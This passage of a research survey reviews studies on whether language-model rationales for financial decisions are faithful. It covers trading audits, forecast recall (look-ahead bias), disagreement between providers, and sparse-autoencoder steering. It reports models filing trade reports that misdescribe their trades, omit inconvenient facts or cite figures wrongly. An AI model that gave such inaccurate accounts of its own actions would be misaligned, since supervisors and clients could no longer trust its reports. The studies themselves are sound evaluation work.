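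The effect was weaker in the GPT-5.4 models and stronger when a model had reported low confidence in its estimates. Current models may be even less susceptible. Zheng also found an influence that would not appear in a conversation. He trained copies of GPT-4o-mini on made-up restaurant reviews. The copy trained on positive reviews chose the stock 51% of the time, compared with 42% for the copy trained on negative ones. With made-up financial news, the figures were 59% and 34%.

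The copies trained on financial news also scored real headlines differently from each other when given the prompt Lopez-Lira and Tang used. On a scale from -1 for bad news to 1 for good news, one copy's average score was 0.20 and the other's was -0.41. The sentence explaining each verdict could be accurate without showing that a copy with different training would have reached the opposite verdict.

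Zheng's experiment shows that irrelevant material can affect a model's investment choice without visibly affecting the estimate that is supposed to support it. The main prompt did not let models give reasons, so the experiment does not show that they lie about them.

### Asking for reasons can change the decision

Asking a language model to explain its choice can influence that choice. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) had 20 language models choose between two gambles, one of which might be a 70% chance of $100. They asked for the choice alone, with a one-sentence explanation, or with a short mathematical explanation, and repeated each prompt ten times.

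For most of the conversational models, which have no special training in mathematical reasoning, the choices varied across the three prompts, so asking for an explanation affected the choices themselves. Ge and colleagues compared each model's choices with those of an imaginary player who always takes the gamble with the higher average payoff. Asking for a one-sentence explanation brought most models closer to this player. Asking for a mathematical explanation often undid some of the improvement, and with Claude Haiku 4.5 both kinds of explanation made the choices worse.

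Reasoning models were steadier than conversational models. Four of the seven that Ge and colleagues discuss barely changed, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1. Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved like the conversational models, and two others changed when asked for mathematics. Reasoning models are probably steadier because they already work through a problem at length before answering, so the request adds little.

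The experiment used variations on only three pairs of gambles and did not control whether a model explained before or after choosing. If the explanation came first, it could have improved the choice, as a chain of thought does. If it came second, the wording of the request must have changed the choice. In either case, a fund should not test a model without rationales and then switch them on for clients, because the model may make different trades when it has to explain them. Nor should the fund ask for reasons only after a trade has lost money, because running the model again with that request may produce a good explanation of a decision it did not originally make.

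### Auditing three thousand trading decisions

The studies above used invented clients or games. In *AStockArena*, Liu, Lai and colleagues (2026) had 13 language models trade ten Chinese technology stocks at real prices in a simulated account, three times a day from March to June 2026. The models could look up prices, news and company announcements, and had to file a report on each of their 3,198 decisions. In 1,070 of these decisions, which Liu and colleagues call trading points, the model made at least one trade that the researchers then examined in full.

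The researchers applied eight checks. Software compared the reports and orders with the account records, while two of the researchers independently judged the reasoning and settled disagreements with two outside financial analysts. An audit gap means that a decision failed a check that applied to it, or that the saved records were not enough to confirm it passed. At least one gap occurred at 781 of the 1,070 trading points, or 73%. For most individual checks, the shares below are calculated from the results for each model.

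| What has to hold | Trading points with a gap |
|---|---|
| The model filed a valid report | 1% |
| The report describes the trades that changed the account | 8% |
| The orders match the change in the account | 7% |
| The system's confirmations match the change in the account | 5% |
| The cited facts match their sources and do not contradict the trade | 34% |
| The report deals with the important facts available at the time | 50% |
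| Statements about the model's own cash, holdings and profits are correct | 15% |
| The reports explain the change since the last trade in the same stock | 9% |

The model definitely failed at least one check at 751 of the 781 points. At the other 30, the only problem was that missing records prevented verification. The headline figure covers only trades. Across all 3,198 decisions, the share with a gap was lower, at 28.5%, partly because decisions without a trade faced only the first four checks.

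Whether a gap shows that a report is unfaithful depends on which check found it. The most common gap was an important fact that the report did not address. For example, a report might quote rising revenue from a document but leave out a large loss in the same document. Liu and colleagues listed the important facts before looking at the model's report, so they could not tailor the list to the trade. The report may still be a faithful account of a careless decision if the model ignored the loss, but if the model took the loss into account and bought anyway, the report left out part of the model's reasoning. To find out which happened, someone would have to remove the loss from the document and run the model again, which Liu and colleagues did not do.

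Rationales can misquote facts. One report, for example, described a company's forecast profit as profit already earned. That error makes the rationale untrue, but the model may still have based its decision on the misreading.

A report that misstates the trade is a clearer failure, because it gives reasons for something that did not happen. This happened in 25% of reports from Qwen3 235B and about 1% from GPT-5.2. But a mismatch may come from a clumsy description of an order, and it does not show that the model traded for other reasons.

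Passing all eight checks would not show that a rationale is faithful either. The model that buys any share quoted below ten dollars could pass them all if it cited Tarnbrook's orders and debt correctly, discussed the bad news in the filings, placed the order it described and got its cash balance right. Liu and colleagues audited the quality of the written record behind each trade. Such an audit is still useful to an investment firm, because a supervisor or client will read that record.

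Returns did not reliably indicate these problems. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest return, 10.8%, but had gaps at 68% of its trading points. GPT-5.2 had the fewest gaps, at 52% of its trading points, but lost 1.4%.

Liu and colleagues also replayed the period without the flagged trades. Leaving out every trade with a gap in its evidence raised the average return by 8.9 percentage points. Leaving out randomly chosen trades, with the same numbers of purchases and sales, raised it by about 5.3 points on average. The audit's result was within the range that random choice often produced, so it does not show that badly justified trades were also bad trades. Most of the flagged trades were sales, so much of the gain probably came from holding shares for longer.

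Newer models make fewer mechanical mistakes. Liu and colleagues later ran GPT-6 Sol through the same months and found no errors in its orders or in its statements about its account. But 41 of its 96 trades had gaps in the evidence, 36 of them confirmed. The researchers ran each model only once, on ten stocks, so the ranking of models could easily change. It seems safer to conclude that it is still difficult to get a model to deal with inconvenient facts, even though it is now easy to record what the model did.

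### Good reasons for each stock, but not for the portfolio

*Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (Xue, 2026) describes TradeArena, a test environment that records each step between a model's rationale and the final trade. The model proposes how much of the portfolio to put into each asset. A separate program then cuts any proposal that breaks the risk limits, and a simulator carries out what is left with realistic costs and delays.

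In one experiment, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made 40 hourly decisions about 51 large US stocks. These included both classes of shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company. The prices of the two classes move almost identically, with a correlation of 0.994. At one point GPT-5.5 proposed weights for the two that added up to 160% of the portfolio, which the risk program cut to 9.5%. Gemini proposed 100%, which the program cut to 5.9%. The models made similar proposals for other pairs of stocks that move closely together, such as the oil companies Exxon Mobil and Chevron.

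The rationales mostly said that each stock had been rising, or made some other point about that company alone. Each reason may have been true and faithful, but together they did not explain the portfolio, because none of them justified betting on the same company twice. Xue takes this as a failure to reason about how stocks move together. GPT-5.5 may instead have used the weights as ratings of each stock, since nobody could put 160% of a portfolio into one company without borrowing. In that case, a clearer request might fix much of the problem.

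The experiment also shows how a model's rationale can fail to fully explain a trade when a risk limit changes the trade afterward. Suppose a client sees that the fund holds 5% in Alphabet, next to a note about the stock's strong momentum. The note may explain why the model wanted Alphabet, but the holding is 5% because the risk limit cut the model's proposal. To explain the holding, the fund would need to show the proposal and the cut as well as the note.

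Xue also tested whether models use the reports they receive about such cuts. Five models made 52 weekly decisions about the S&P 500, bitcoin and ether. In one version they received true reports on how the risk program had changed their earlier proposals, in another they received reports with made-up figures, and in a third they received none. Xue then measured how much the program still had to change the proposals toward the end of the year.

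| Model | True reports | Made-up reports | No reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.235 | 0.438 | 0.531 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.462 | 0.519 | 0.519 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.504 | 0.592 | 0.615 |
| GLM-5 | 0.546 | 0.550 | 0.592 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.596 | 0.573 | 0.573 |

A value of 0.5 means the program changed the weights by a total of 50% of the portfolio. Gemini's proposals fitted the limits much better when its reports were true, which suggests that it used their contents. That would be some reason to believe Gemini if it wrote that it was buying less because of earlier cuts. The same explanation from GLM-5 or Kimi K2.5 would deserve more doubt, because true reports helped them little or not at all. Each version was run only once, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

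This is a changed-fact test, but like the other studies of trading and advice, it does not check whether the written reasons mentioned the input that mattered.

### Which problem each study establishes

A rationale can cite a feature that had no influence, or give the wrong direction for one that did. It can also omit an influence, or give reasons that do not fit what the model or the fund then did. The studies provide much stronger evidence on some of these problems than on others.

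| Problem | Evidence in finance | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Misreported influence | AlMarri and colleagues found labels that matched SHAP values in 41% of comparisons when models also explained them | Reasons for a particular decision, from a more capable model |
| Unstated influence | Zheng changed choices with irrelevant pictures, and Ge and colleagues with the request for an explanation | Written reasons in which to look for the influence |
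| Action that does not match the reasons | Liu and colleagues found misdescribed trades at 8% of trading points, and Xue found portfolios that the reasons for single stocks did not support | Whether the model, the output format or other software caused the mismatch |

The evidence that irrelevant material influences financial choices is the strongest, because Zheng and Ge and colleagues changed one thing at a time and saw the choices change. Mismatches between reports and trades are also well documented, though newer models seem to avoid the simplest ones. The evidence is weakest for misreported influences, the problem that matters most to a portfolio manager who wants to know whether orders and debt really led to the "buy" on Tarnbrook.

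Ross and Lo's method could provide better evidence with little extra work, because their models have already written a rationale for each of 1,000 clients. A researcher could pick out the rationales that list the client's age as a factor in the allocation, change only the age, and run the model again several times. If the portfolios usually stayed the same, most of those rationales would be wrong about age affecting the allocation.

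## Checking the facts in a rationale and ruling out recall

Suppose a test of this kind showed that a model based its "buy" on Tarnbrook's orders and debt. The rationale would be faithful, but the order figure might come from another company's accounts. If the forecast was for a past date, the model might also have learned from its training text that the shares went up. An investor also has to check whether the rationale is correct, and whether the forecast would have been as good if the model had never seen the outcome.

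### Six verdicts on one headline

A well-written rationale doesn't help with either check. In *When Machines Disagree*, Cheng, Hu and Li (2026) sent news headlines to language models from six providers and asked whether each headline was good or bad for the company's shares, with a score from 0 to 100 and a reason of fewer than 30 words. One headline reported that the cinema chain AMC had sold its stake in a Saudi joint venture and was switching to a licensing partnership. The models' verdicts for the next day are below, with the reasons shortened.

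| Provider | Verdict and score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Good, 70 | Licensing is a positive strategic move |
| Microsoft Azure | Good, 70 | The new strategy could increase revenue |
| Meta | Good, 75 | The focus on licensing may create optimism |
| Mistral | Good, 75 | The sale may bring in cash |
| Google | Bad, 35 | AMC loses a direct source of revenue |
| OpenAI | Bad, 40 | Investors may dislike the sale |

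Any of these reasons would look sensible on its own, but the news cannot be both good and bad for the next day's price. Azure and OpenAI gave opposite answers even though both were running the same model, gpt-4o-mini. A portfolio manager who saw only one of those answers could not have told from the text that the other service's answer was the opposite.

The full sample covers 3,895 US stocks in 2023 and 2024. Verdicts about the following week varied most, with a spread of 39% of the average score, compared with 12% for the next day. When the verdicts disagreed more, returns over the following days were slightly lower. This link weakened during ChatGPT outages, which Cheng and colleagues take as a sign that investors who rely on different models end up disagreeing, but the outage result is only marginally significant.

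The models were small and are now old, so current ones may agree more often. Asking several models is still an easy way to check how much a verdict depends on the choice of model. Models can agree and still be wrong, because those that learned from similar text can share a mistake.

### Wrong companies and impossible averages

In *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, a working paper from Spain's securities regulator, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk (2026) examined the analysis behind such verdicts. On the first trading day of each month from April 2025 to January 2026, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity to score the 35 companies in the Ibex 35, Spain's main share index. A score near 1 was a forecast that the shares would beat the index that month.

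The researchers questioned the model in three ways. The simple question let the model choose its own method. The detailed prompt specified six categories, such as valuation and recent news, each with two measures and fixed weights. In the third version, a person reviewed the answers to the detailed prompt and had the model correct its mistakes over several rounds. The paper calls this third version chain-of-thought reasoning, but the important difference from the detailed prompt is the human review.

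The detailed prompt makes the arithmetic easy to check. Valuation counts for 20% of the total score, and is itself weighted 60% on the price-to-earnings ratio and 40% on the price-to-book ratio. If a company scores 0.8 on price-to-earnings and 0.5 on price-to-book, its valuation score is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68, which adds 0.2 × 0.68 = 0.136 to the total. The models sometimes gave category scores outside the range of the two numbers they were averaging, so they must have made arithmetic errors.

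Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk sorted the errors into four classes.

| Class of error | Example | How to catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding data | Used the accounts of Amadeus Fire, a German staffing company, for the Spanish travel technology company Amadeus IT Group | Open the source |
| Financial interpretation | Treated a low price-to-earnings ratio as a bad sign, not as a possible sign of cheap shares | Ask someone who knows the ratio |
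| Calculation | Gave a weighted score of 0.71 when the correct result was 0.56 | Recalculate it |
| Reviewing and explaining its own work | Corrected a company's return on equity in words but kept using the wrong figure | Compare the correction with the final calculation |

Some of the errors also show that a rationale is unfaithful. In one case, a model presented new calculations but repeated the final score from an earlier answer, so the new calculations cannot have produced that score. Anyone could find this error with a spreadsheet, without rerunning the model.

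Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk describe a "fluency trap", in which confident prose hides wrong numbers. They recommend that users make the model show its intermediate steps and cite a source for every figure, and then check the steps and the sources, which a model can invent or misread.

The study gives no error rates, so it shows what can go wrong but not how often. It reports that errors became less common over the ten months, although all four classes still occurred in January 2026. Software can catch arithmetic mistakes, but spotting a misread ratio or an unsuitable comparison usually takes someone who knows the subject.

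### What human review added

For each system and way of asking, Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk simulated a portfolio that bought the five shares with the highest scores and bet against the five with the lowest. The table shows averages over the four systems.

| Way of asking | Monthly return above the index | Correct on whether a share would beat the index |
|---|---|---|
| Simple question | 0.35% | 55.4% |
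| Detailed prompt | 2.24% | 57.9% |
| Detailed prompt and human review | 3.04% | 57.1% |

The extra return was indistinguishable from zero with the simple question. With the detailed prompt, it was statistically significant for Gemini and Perplexity but not for ChatGPT or DeepSeek. After human review, it was significant for all four, though only weakly for DeepSeek. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk conclude that language models can beat the market but need substantial human oversight to do so reliably.

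The returns only weakly support the second half of that conclusion. Most of the improvement came from the detailed prompt. Human review added 0.8 percentage points a month, but a typical portfolio's extra return varied by about 4 points from month to month. Over ten months, that difference could easily be luck unless the reviewed and unreviewed portfolios moved very closely together. Review also did not improve overall accuracy, since about 12 fewer of the 1,400 forecasts were correct.

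A spreadsheet that applied the same weights to correct data would have been a useful comparison. If it had earned as much, the returns would be attributable to the formula rather than the language models.

Adding official company filings also had mixed results. It raised the extra return to 1.02% a month with the simple question, but with human review, the average fell from 3.0% to 2.0%. Most of that drop came from DeepSeek, which often failed to read long documents in full.

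The case for checking facts does not depend on these returns, because an investor should not buy shares in one company based on another company's accounts. But the reviewed portfolios have another weakness, which is that the review could continue after the first trading day of the month. The reviewers used only information from before that day, but they could have seen later price movements, which might have affected which mistakes they noticed.

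### Knowing what the price did

A language model can have the same advantage on a much larger scale, because its training text includes both a given day's news and later articles about what happened next. Researchers often test a model by giving it old headlines and comparing its forecasts with the returns that followed. If the model has memorized some of those returns, it will seem more skillful than it is, a problem called look-ahead bias. SEP's reflection step showed the model known outcomes openly, whereas these outcomes are hidden in the model's weights.

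*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) gives an example from July 28, 2020, when the photography company Kodak announced a government loan to make ingredients for Covid-19 drugs. Given the headline, Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, rated the news good for the shares with full confidence. Its reason, that the loan "boosts prospects", was sound. But when given only Kodak's name and the next day's date, the model put a probability of about 99.99% on the shares having gone up, and they had in fact risen by roughly 318%.

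Tests of faithfulness might not reveal a problem. If a tester changed the headline to say that Kodak had lost the loan, the model might well change its verdict, because it does respond to headlines. But with the real headline, the news and the model's memory both point to "good", so the model's record doesn't show how well it would have done on the news alone. An investor needs to know this, because the model will have no memory of next month's returns.

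### Measuring recall

Gao and colleagues describe a contaminated forecast with a formula:

forecast = honest forecast + γ × L × surprise

The honest forecast is what the headline justifies, and the surprise is the part of the return that nobody could have predicted from it. L measures how much of the outcome the model has memorized, and γ measures how much of that memory gets into the forecast. Both run from 0 to 1. Suppose a headline justifies a forecast of 0.1% and the shares then rise by a further 5%. If L is 0.9 and γ is 0.2, the model forecasts 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 × 5 = 1.0%. A researcher who sees that forecast before a large gain will probably credit the model's analysis of the headline, although 0.9 percentage points of it came from memory.

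To estimate L, Gao and colleagues ask the model whether a company's shares went up or down on a certain date. They give it no news and tell it to answer "unknown" if it does not recall. They then read the probability of each answer before the model writes anything. The recall score is the sum of the probabilities of "up" and "down". If the probabilities are 50% for "up", 20% for "down" and 30% for "unknown", the score is 0.7.

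A high score shows only that the model commits to an answer, not that the answer is right. Among 91,357 Bloomberg headlines from 2012 to 2023, the model's recalled direction predicted the next day's return only where the recall score was high. Even there the link was weak. Moving from no leaning either way to certainty of a rise was associated with a return only about 0.3 percentage points higher, while daily returns had a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. Kodak is therefore an extreme case, and much of the model's confident recall must have been vague or wrong.

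The main test is a regression:

return = β₁ × forecast + β₂ × recall + β₃ × (forecast × recall)

In practice, the regression also allows for differences between companies and between dates. If memory plays no part, a forecast should be equally informative whether recall is high or low, and β₃ should be zero. A positive β₃ means forecasts are more informative for dates the model seems to have memorized.

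For headlines, the forecast was 1 for good news, 0 for neutral and −1 for bad. On average, the next-day return was 0.21 percentage points higher for each step up in the forecast. The estimated effect was 0.14 points where the recall score was 0 and 0.30 points where it was 1. Gao and colleagues report this as a 32% stronger effect for each standard deviation of recall. If all of the difference came from memory, a rough calculation suggests that removing memory would reduce the average effect by about a third.

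In the second application, the model used nearly 107,000 transcripts of earnings calls to forecast whether each company would raise its investment in buildings and equipment. The test compared these forecasts with actual spending two quarters later. The effect was 12% stronger for each standard deviation of recall, which was barely statistically significant. The average recall score was at most about 0.05 in any year, so by a similar rough calculation, recall could account for less than 5% of the average effect. Recall was evidently much stronger for dramatic share prices than for companies' quarterly spending.

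Recall scores fell almost to zero for dates after the model's training text ended in December 2023, which is good evidence that the scores measure exposure in training. The headline forecasts still predicted returns in 2024, when each step up in the forecast was associated with a return 0.44 points higher, so the model's apparent skill was not just memory. The regression also found no significant β₃ for 2024, but this adds little evidence because the recall scores hardly varied, which makes the effect of recall hard to estimate.

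The positive β₃ before 2024 may have another explanation. Recall was highest in 2020, when pandemic news was moving prices sharply. Headlines may have mattered more on the days that later received the most coverage.

The test is also better at detecting recall than at ruling it out. In the formula above, an honest forecast and a perfectly remembered return would both move one for one with the actual return, on average. The regression could therefore miss a model that reported exactly what it remembered, and the proof relies on the assumption that forecasts do not become less informative as recall rises.

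### Trying to filter out remembered forecasts

An investor would like to know which forecasts came from memory. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *MemGuard-Alpha*, tried to find out with membership inference, which uses the probabilities a model assigns to a text to guess whether it was trained on that text. Models usually assign higher probabilities to text from their training data. The researchers computed membership-inference scores for seven open models on prompts about 50 large US companies. For each company and date, they discarded the forecasts of the models with the highest scores and averaged the rest.

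The first version of the paper reported a Sharpe ratio of 4.11 for this method, but the second version withdraws that result. Roy and colleagues had charged trading costs to the comparison strategies but not to their own. They had also treated dates about three weeks apart as consecutive trading days, which made the Sharpe ratios about 4.5 times too high. After further corrections and with more dates, the filtered forecasts had a Sharpe ratio of 0.37, against 0.22 for all seven models together. Simply leaving out the worst model gave 0.38, and holding equal amounts of all 50 shares gave 0.96.

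One version of the scores distinguished perfectly between dates before and after the end of a model's training, but only because its inputs included the time between the two, which revealed the answer. Roy and colleagues then kept the date fixed and tested whether the scores could identify which of the seven models had that date in their training period. The best methods ranked a model whose training period included the date above one whose did not 99% of the time. But some models predict almost any text better than others do, and the scores reflected this difference rather than recall. After Roy and colleagues adjusted for it, the figure fell to between 49% and 54% across the five methods, where guessing would get 50%.

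None of the seven models had more than 7 billion weights, and larger models may memorize more. The failure also does not apply directly to the method of Gao and colleagues, which tests for recall of the outcome itself and calculates the recall score without using the date training ended. But their regression needs thousands of forecasts, and its result applies only to the set as a whole. A fund could drop forecasts with high recall scores from a historical test, though a low score would not prove that any one forecast was free of recall.

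### Removing the memory, or asking before the outcome

The easiest way to prevent recall is to hide names and dates, for example by replacing "Tarnbrook" with "Company A" and deleting the year. The model may still identify the company from other details, and Gao and colleagues cite research in which masking failed to prevent recall. Masking also removes information an analyst would use, such as who the company's competitors are. Roy and colleagues cite a study of earnings calls in which losing this information usually did more harm than the bias that masking was meant to remove.

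Another approach is to train a model only on text from before a certain date, so that it cannot remember later returns if the dates on that text are right. Roy and colleagues describe research in which models of this kind earned Sharpe ratios from news similar to those of a much larger ordinary model, which suggests that look-ahead bias was modest in that setting. However, training a model as large as the leading ones costs millions of dollars, and a fund would need a new one for each starting date. A good result from a small model of this kind also would not show that the fund's own model can forecast without recall.

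The most convincing way to rule out recall is to record the forecast before anyone knows the outcome, as the Spanish study did for its unreviewed forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a large test of this kind on the forecasting website Metaculus. A team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still did better than every individual bot.

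Recall cannot explain these scores, so AI systems can evidently forecast real events about as well as a team of skilled people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result from another test, which compares AI systems with people who have exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that those people made their forecasts in July 2024 and the AI systems have been improving since. This objection applies less to Wilson's result because the two teams competed in the same season.

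Neither test is strong evidence about picking shares, which requires knowing something that the price does not already reflect. Collecting enough live forecasts of returns takes years, and a fund may have replaced its model by then. The four systems in the Spanish study changed repeatedly within ten months. A fund should therefore save the exact model version along with each forecast and rationale, so that it does not credit a new model with an old one's record.

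Making a forecast in advance also does not show that it came from the stated reasons. Some questions on ForecastBench come with a price from a prediction market, where people bet on the answer. According to *The copier line*, 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the market price they were shown, so they would have scored better by copying it. A bot that copied the price could still write a thoughtful paragraph about the evidence. Similarly, a model could copy analysts' published price targets for Tarnbrook. The fund could check for this by removing the targets from the input and running the model again.

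## Looking inside the language model

A fund can test a model by changing its input or its written reasons and comparing the answers. Anyone with the model's weights can also record the numbers it computes between input and answer, and change them while it runs. This approach, called mechanistic interpretability, does not rely on the model's written reasons.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. For every piece of text, each layer passes a list of numbers, called its activations, to the next layer. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open model from Google, each list has 3,584 numbers. Most researchers have assumed that a single number has no clear meaning, because the model must represent far more concepts than each list has numbers and so spreads each concept over many of them.

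A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that rewrites this list as a mix of a few patterns from a much longer catalog. Researchers call these patterns features. This report calls them "internal features" because they lie inside the model, unlike inputs such as a debt ratio.

Suppose a layer had only two numbers, and the autoencoder had learned three internal features: debt (1, 0), growth (0, 1) and risk (0.6, 0.8). The activations (1.2, 1.6) are then 2 × risk, but they are also 1.2 × debt plus 1.6 × growth. Training the autoencoder minimizes

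loss = ‖r − r̂‖² + λ × number of active features

Here r stands for the original activations, r̂ for the activations rebuilt from the features, and λ for the penalty on each active feature. Both descriptions rebuild the activations perfectly, but the first uses only one feature, so its loss is lower.

The autoencoder learns its features from ordinary text, and nothing in this training gives them names. Usually another language model reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and guesses what they have in common. Researchers can test the guess by steering, which means adding a multiple α of the feature's pattern d to the activations and letting the remaining layers run:

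steered activations = r + αd

Setting α = 1 for the "risk" feature changes the activations from (1.2, 1.6) to (1.8, 2.4). A negative α weakens the feature. If strengthening "risk" makes the model choose safer investments, the feature influences the choice in the way its label suggests.

### A scan of economic forecasts

Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026), in *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, applied this method to Gemma-2-9B-IT. They used an autoencoder with 131,072 features that Google DeepMind had already trained on one of the model's middle layers. Many of these features concern subjects such as cooking or sports, so they first chose 46 topics to use as labels, including leverage, monetary policy and risk aversion. They had a GPT model write phrases that a financial journalist might use about each topic, then kept the 7,278 features (5.6%) that responded strongly to one topic and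 much less to the others.

To check these labels, they repeatedly asked Gemma for three economic concepts while steering it toward different topics. Strengthening the features for derivatives produced words such as "option" and "straddle".

Gemma then read *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2000 to 2021 and predicted whether each piece of news would raise or lower 14 economic quantities. Chen and colleagues estimated each feature's contribution to a prediction as

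contribution = activation × gradient of log(p(increase) / p(decrease))

The gradient is the rate at which the log-odds change as the feature becomes more active. Corporate finance topics made up 61% of the contributions to forecasts of business investment. Topics about financial markets made up the largest share, 31%, for forecasts of interest rates on top-rated corporate bonds.

They compared this scan with Gemma's own account. In a separate prompt, Gemma made a prediction from each article and divided 100 points among the topics by importance. The correlation between average points and average contributions across the 46 topics was statistically significant for ten of the 14 quantities. The exceptions included the Treasury-bill rate and the corporate bond rate. The paper's description of the results as partial agreement fits them better than the phrase "stark disconnect" in its abstract.

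Some of the disagreement may also come from the scan. Chen and colleagues averaged contributions within each month before dropping their signs, so a topic that raised half the forecasts and lowered the other half could appear unimportant. Gemma's points cannot cancel out like this. The gradient also measures only the effect of a small change. Still, Gemma's points applied to particular articles, whereas the lending audits reported only models' general statements about a feature. The study therefore comes closer to testing a rationale, although it compares averages rather than individual explanations.

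### Steering risk aversion and optimism

In another experiment, Gemma chose between US Treasuries and a fund that tracks the S&P 500. Chen and colleagues made it more cautious either by telling it to be 10%, 20% or more "risk-averse", or by strengthening one internal feature. Strengthening the feature raised the probability of choosing Treasuries gradually, while the instructions caused sudden jumps. The change was gradual partly because they had chosen each strength to move the probability by an equal step.

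Gemma also chose between two equally risky projects, one worth $12 million and the other $7 million. Caution should not affect this choice, and the steered model chose the $12 million project at every steering strength. A strong enough instruction to be risk-averse made it choose the $7 million project. The scan showed that this instruction had also weakened features for capital budgeting and strengthened features for hedging. A fund that tells its model to act as a cautious investor may therefore change more than its caution. Chen and colleagues report that steering the risk-aversion feature also changed other features, but by much less.

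Steering could change both a forecast and its rationale. Given a description of a housing crisis, Gemma predicted that the Treasury-bill rate would rise because investors would rush to buy safe assets, but such buying pushes the rate down. Chen and colleagues strengthened a feature for quantitative easing, in which a central bank buys bonds to lower interest rates. Gemma then predicted that the rate would fall because central banks cut rates in a crisis. The same change removed a large error from its forecasts for 2008.

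The experiment shows that this feature can influence the forecast, but not that its weakness caused the original mistake. Adding a reminder about central banks to the prompt might have worked too, and the researchers already knew what had happened to rates in 2008.

To study optimism, they had Gemma classify 2.1 million Reuters news alerts about US-listed companies from 2015 to 2024 as good or bad for their shares. They then varied the strength of a feature for positive sentiment.

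| Steering strength | Alerts called good | Average same-day return, good | Average same-day return, bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | 58.4% | 1.05% | −0.67% |
| 0 | 67.6% | 0.95% | −0.94% |
| +100 | 77.4% | 0.83% | −1.38% |

Weakening the feature made Gemma more selective in labelling news as good. It also raised the Sharpe ratio of a portfolio that bought shares with good news and bet against those with bad news from 4.24 to 4.51. By contrast, instructing Gemma to be less optimistic cut the share of alerts it labelled good to 0.2% or less.

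An investor should not expect Sharpe ratios this high. The paper reports no trading costs, which would probably take much of the profit from a portfolio that changes every day, and Gemma may have memorized some of the returns. Chen and colleagues argue that recall would help the steered and unsteered versions equally. That is a reasonable defense of the comparison between them, but recall could still have inflated both ratios.

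### Forecasting returns from labeled features

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the labeled features keep the information that predicts returns. They fed the features of each Reuters alert into a logistic regression, which they retrained every year on the previous four years of data. Each day they bought the fifth of companies with the best forecasts and bet against the fifth with the worst. For comparison, they trained the same kind of regression on the ordinary activations from Gemma's final layer.

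| Inputs to the regression | Sharpe ratio, equal holdings | Sharpe ratio, holdings weighted by company value | Correct direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-layer activations | 3.67 | 1.55 | 50.90% |
| 10 labeled features | 3.44 | 1.73 | 50.92% |
| 50 labeled features | 3.84 | 1.71 | 51.14% |
| All 7,278 labeled features | 5.22 | 1.99 | 51.45% |

Using only labeled features did not reduce performance by these measures. But the results for 10 and 50 features are probably too good, because Chen and colleagues selected those features using all the training periods, so the selection for the early years drew on later data. The full set avoids this problem, but its features come from a middle layer, so its advantage over the final-layer activations may come from the layer rather than the labels. A regression on the middle layer's ordinary activations would test this.

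A person could interpret a regression with ten labeled inputs. Here, eight were about the wider economy or financial markets and two were about corporate finance. The coefficients would be much harder to interpret with 7,278 inputs, many of them probably correlated. In either case, the coefficients explain the regression's forecast, not a "buy" that Gemma writes itself.

### Experiments at Barclays

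In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2025), two quantitative analysts at Barclays, had earlier tried similar methods on a smaller Gemma model. The trade publication Risk.net published *Beyond the black box* (2026) as a technical paper in September 2026.

Tatsat and Shater had the model label its own features. They asked it "What is the meaning of the word 'X'?" while steering the activations for "X" toward one feature, and used the answer as the label. For feature 471, the answer described credit and financial risk. They also asked the model to rate statements about companies on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive, and compared its answers with human ratings. Strengthening feature 471 raised the number of very positive statements the model rated correctly from 654 to 953.

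This adjusts a model with little computation and no retraining. However, someone who knew only the label "credit risk" might have expected more warnings rather than more "very positive" ratings. The paper also reports no comparison with an unrelated feature steered by the same amount, so it is unclear how much of the improvement had to do with credit risk.

They also trained a decision tree to predict share price movements from the features that headlines activated. The most important features included financial terms and stock tickers, but also place names. A person can at least see that the tree relies on place names and question it. The paper gives no accuracy score for the tree, so these features may not be useful for predicting prices.

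Another experiment flagged loan notes that activated many features related to bias. A note that called an applicant high-risk for being "a single mother with irregular income" scored 0.41, and one that mentioned only income and debt scored 0.25. The examples were invented and the bias was stated openly, so a keyword search might have caught it. A harder test would use a model that relies on an applicant's sex but writes only about income.

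### A perfect result that failed its controls

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily a scan can mislead. It studies a Mamba network, which reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running summary. The network, which was not a language model, forecast five-day returns for 50 large US companies from daily market and economic data.

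In an earlier version of the paper, internal features identified whether the market was rising, falling or moving sideways with a perfect F1 score of 1.00. The F1 score combines how many cases a method finds with how often it is right. But the variables that defined the three market states overlapped with the network's inputs, and the researchers had also trained the network to name the state. The new version removes the overlapping inputs and this extra training.

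| Method of identifying the market's state | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Internal features, original design | 1.00 |
| Internal features, with controls | 0.398 |
| Logistic regression on the raw inputs | 0.435 |
| Internal features of an untrained network | 0.364 |

An autoencoder can find patterns in an untrained network's activations because they carry information about the inputs, even though the network has learned nothing about markets. The trained network's features did little better than the untrained network's, and worse than a simple regression. Roy and colleagues withdrew all five of their earlier findings, which had passed the usual checks.

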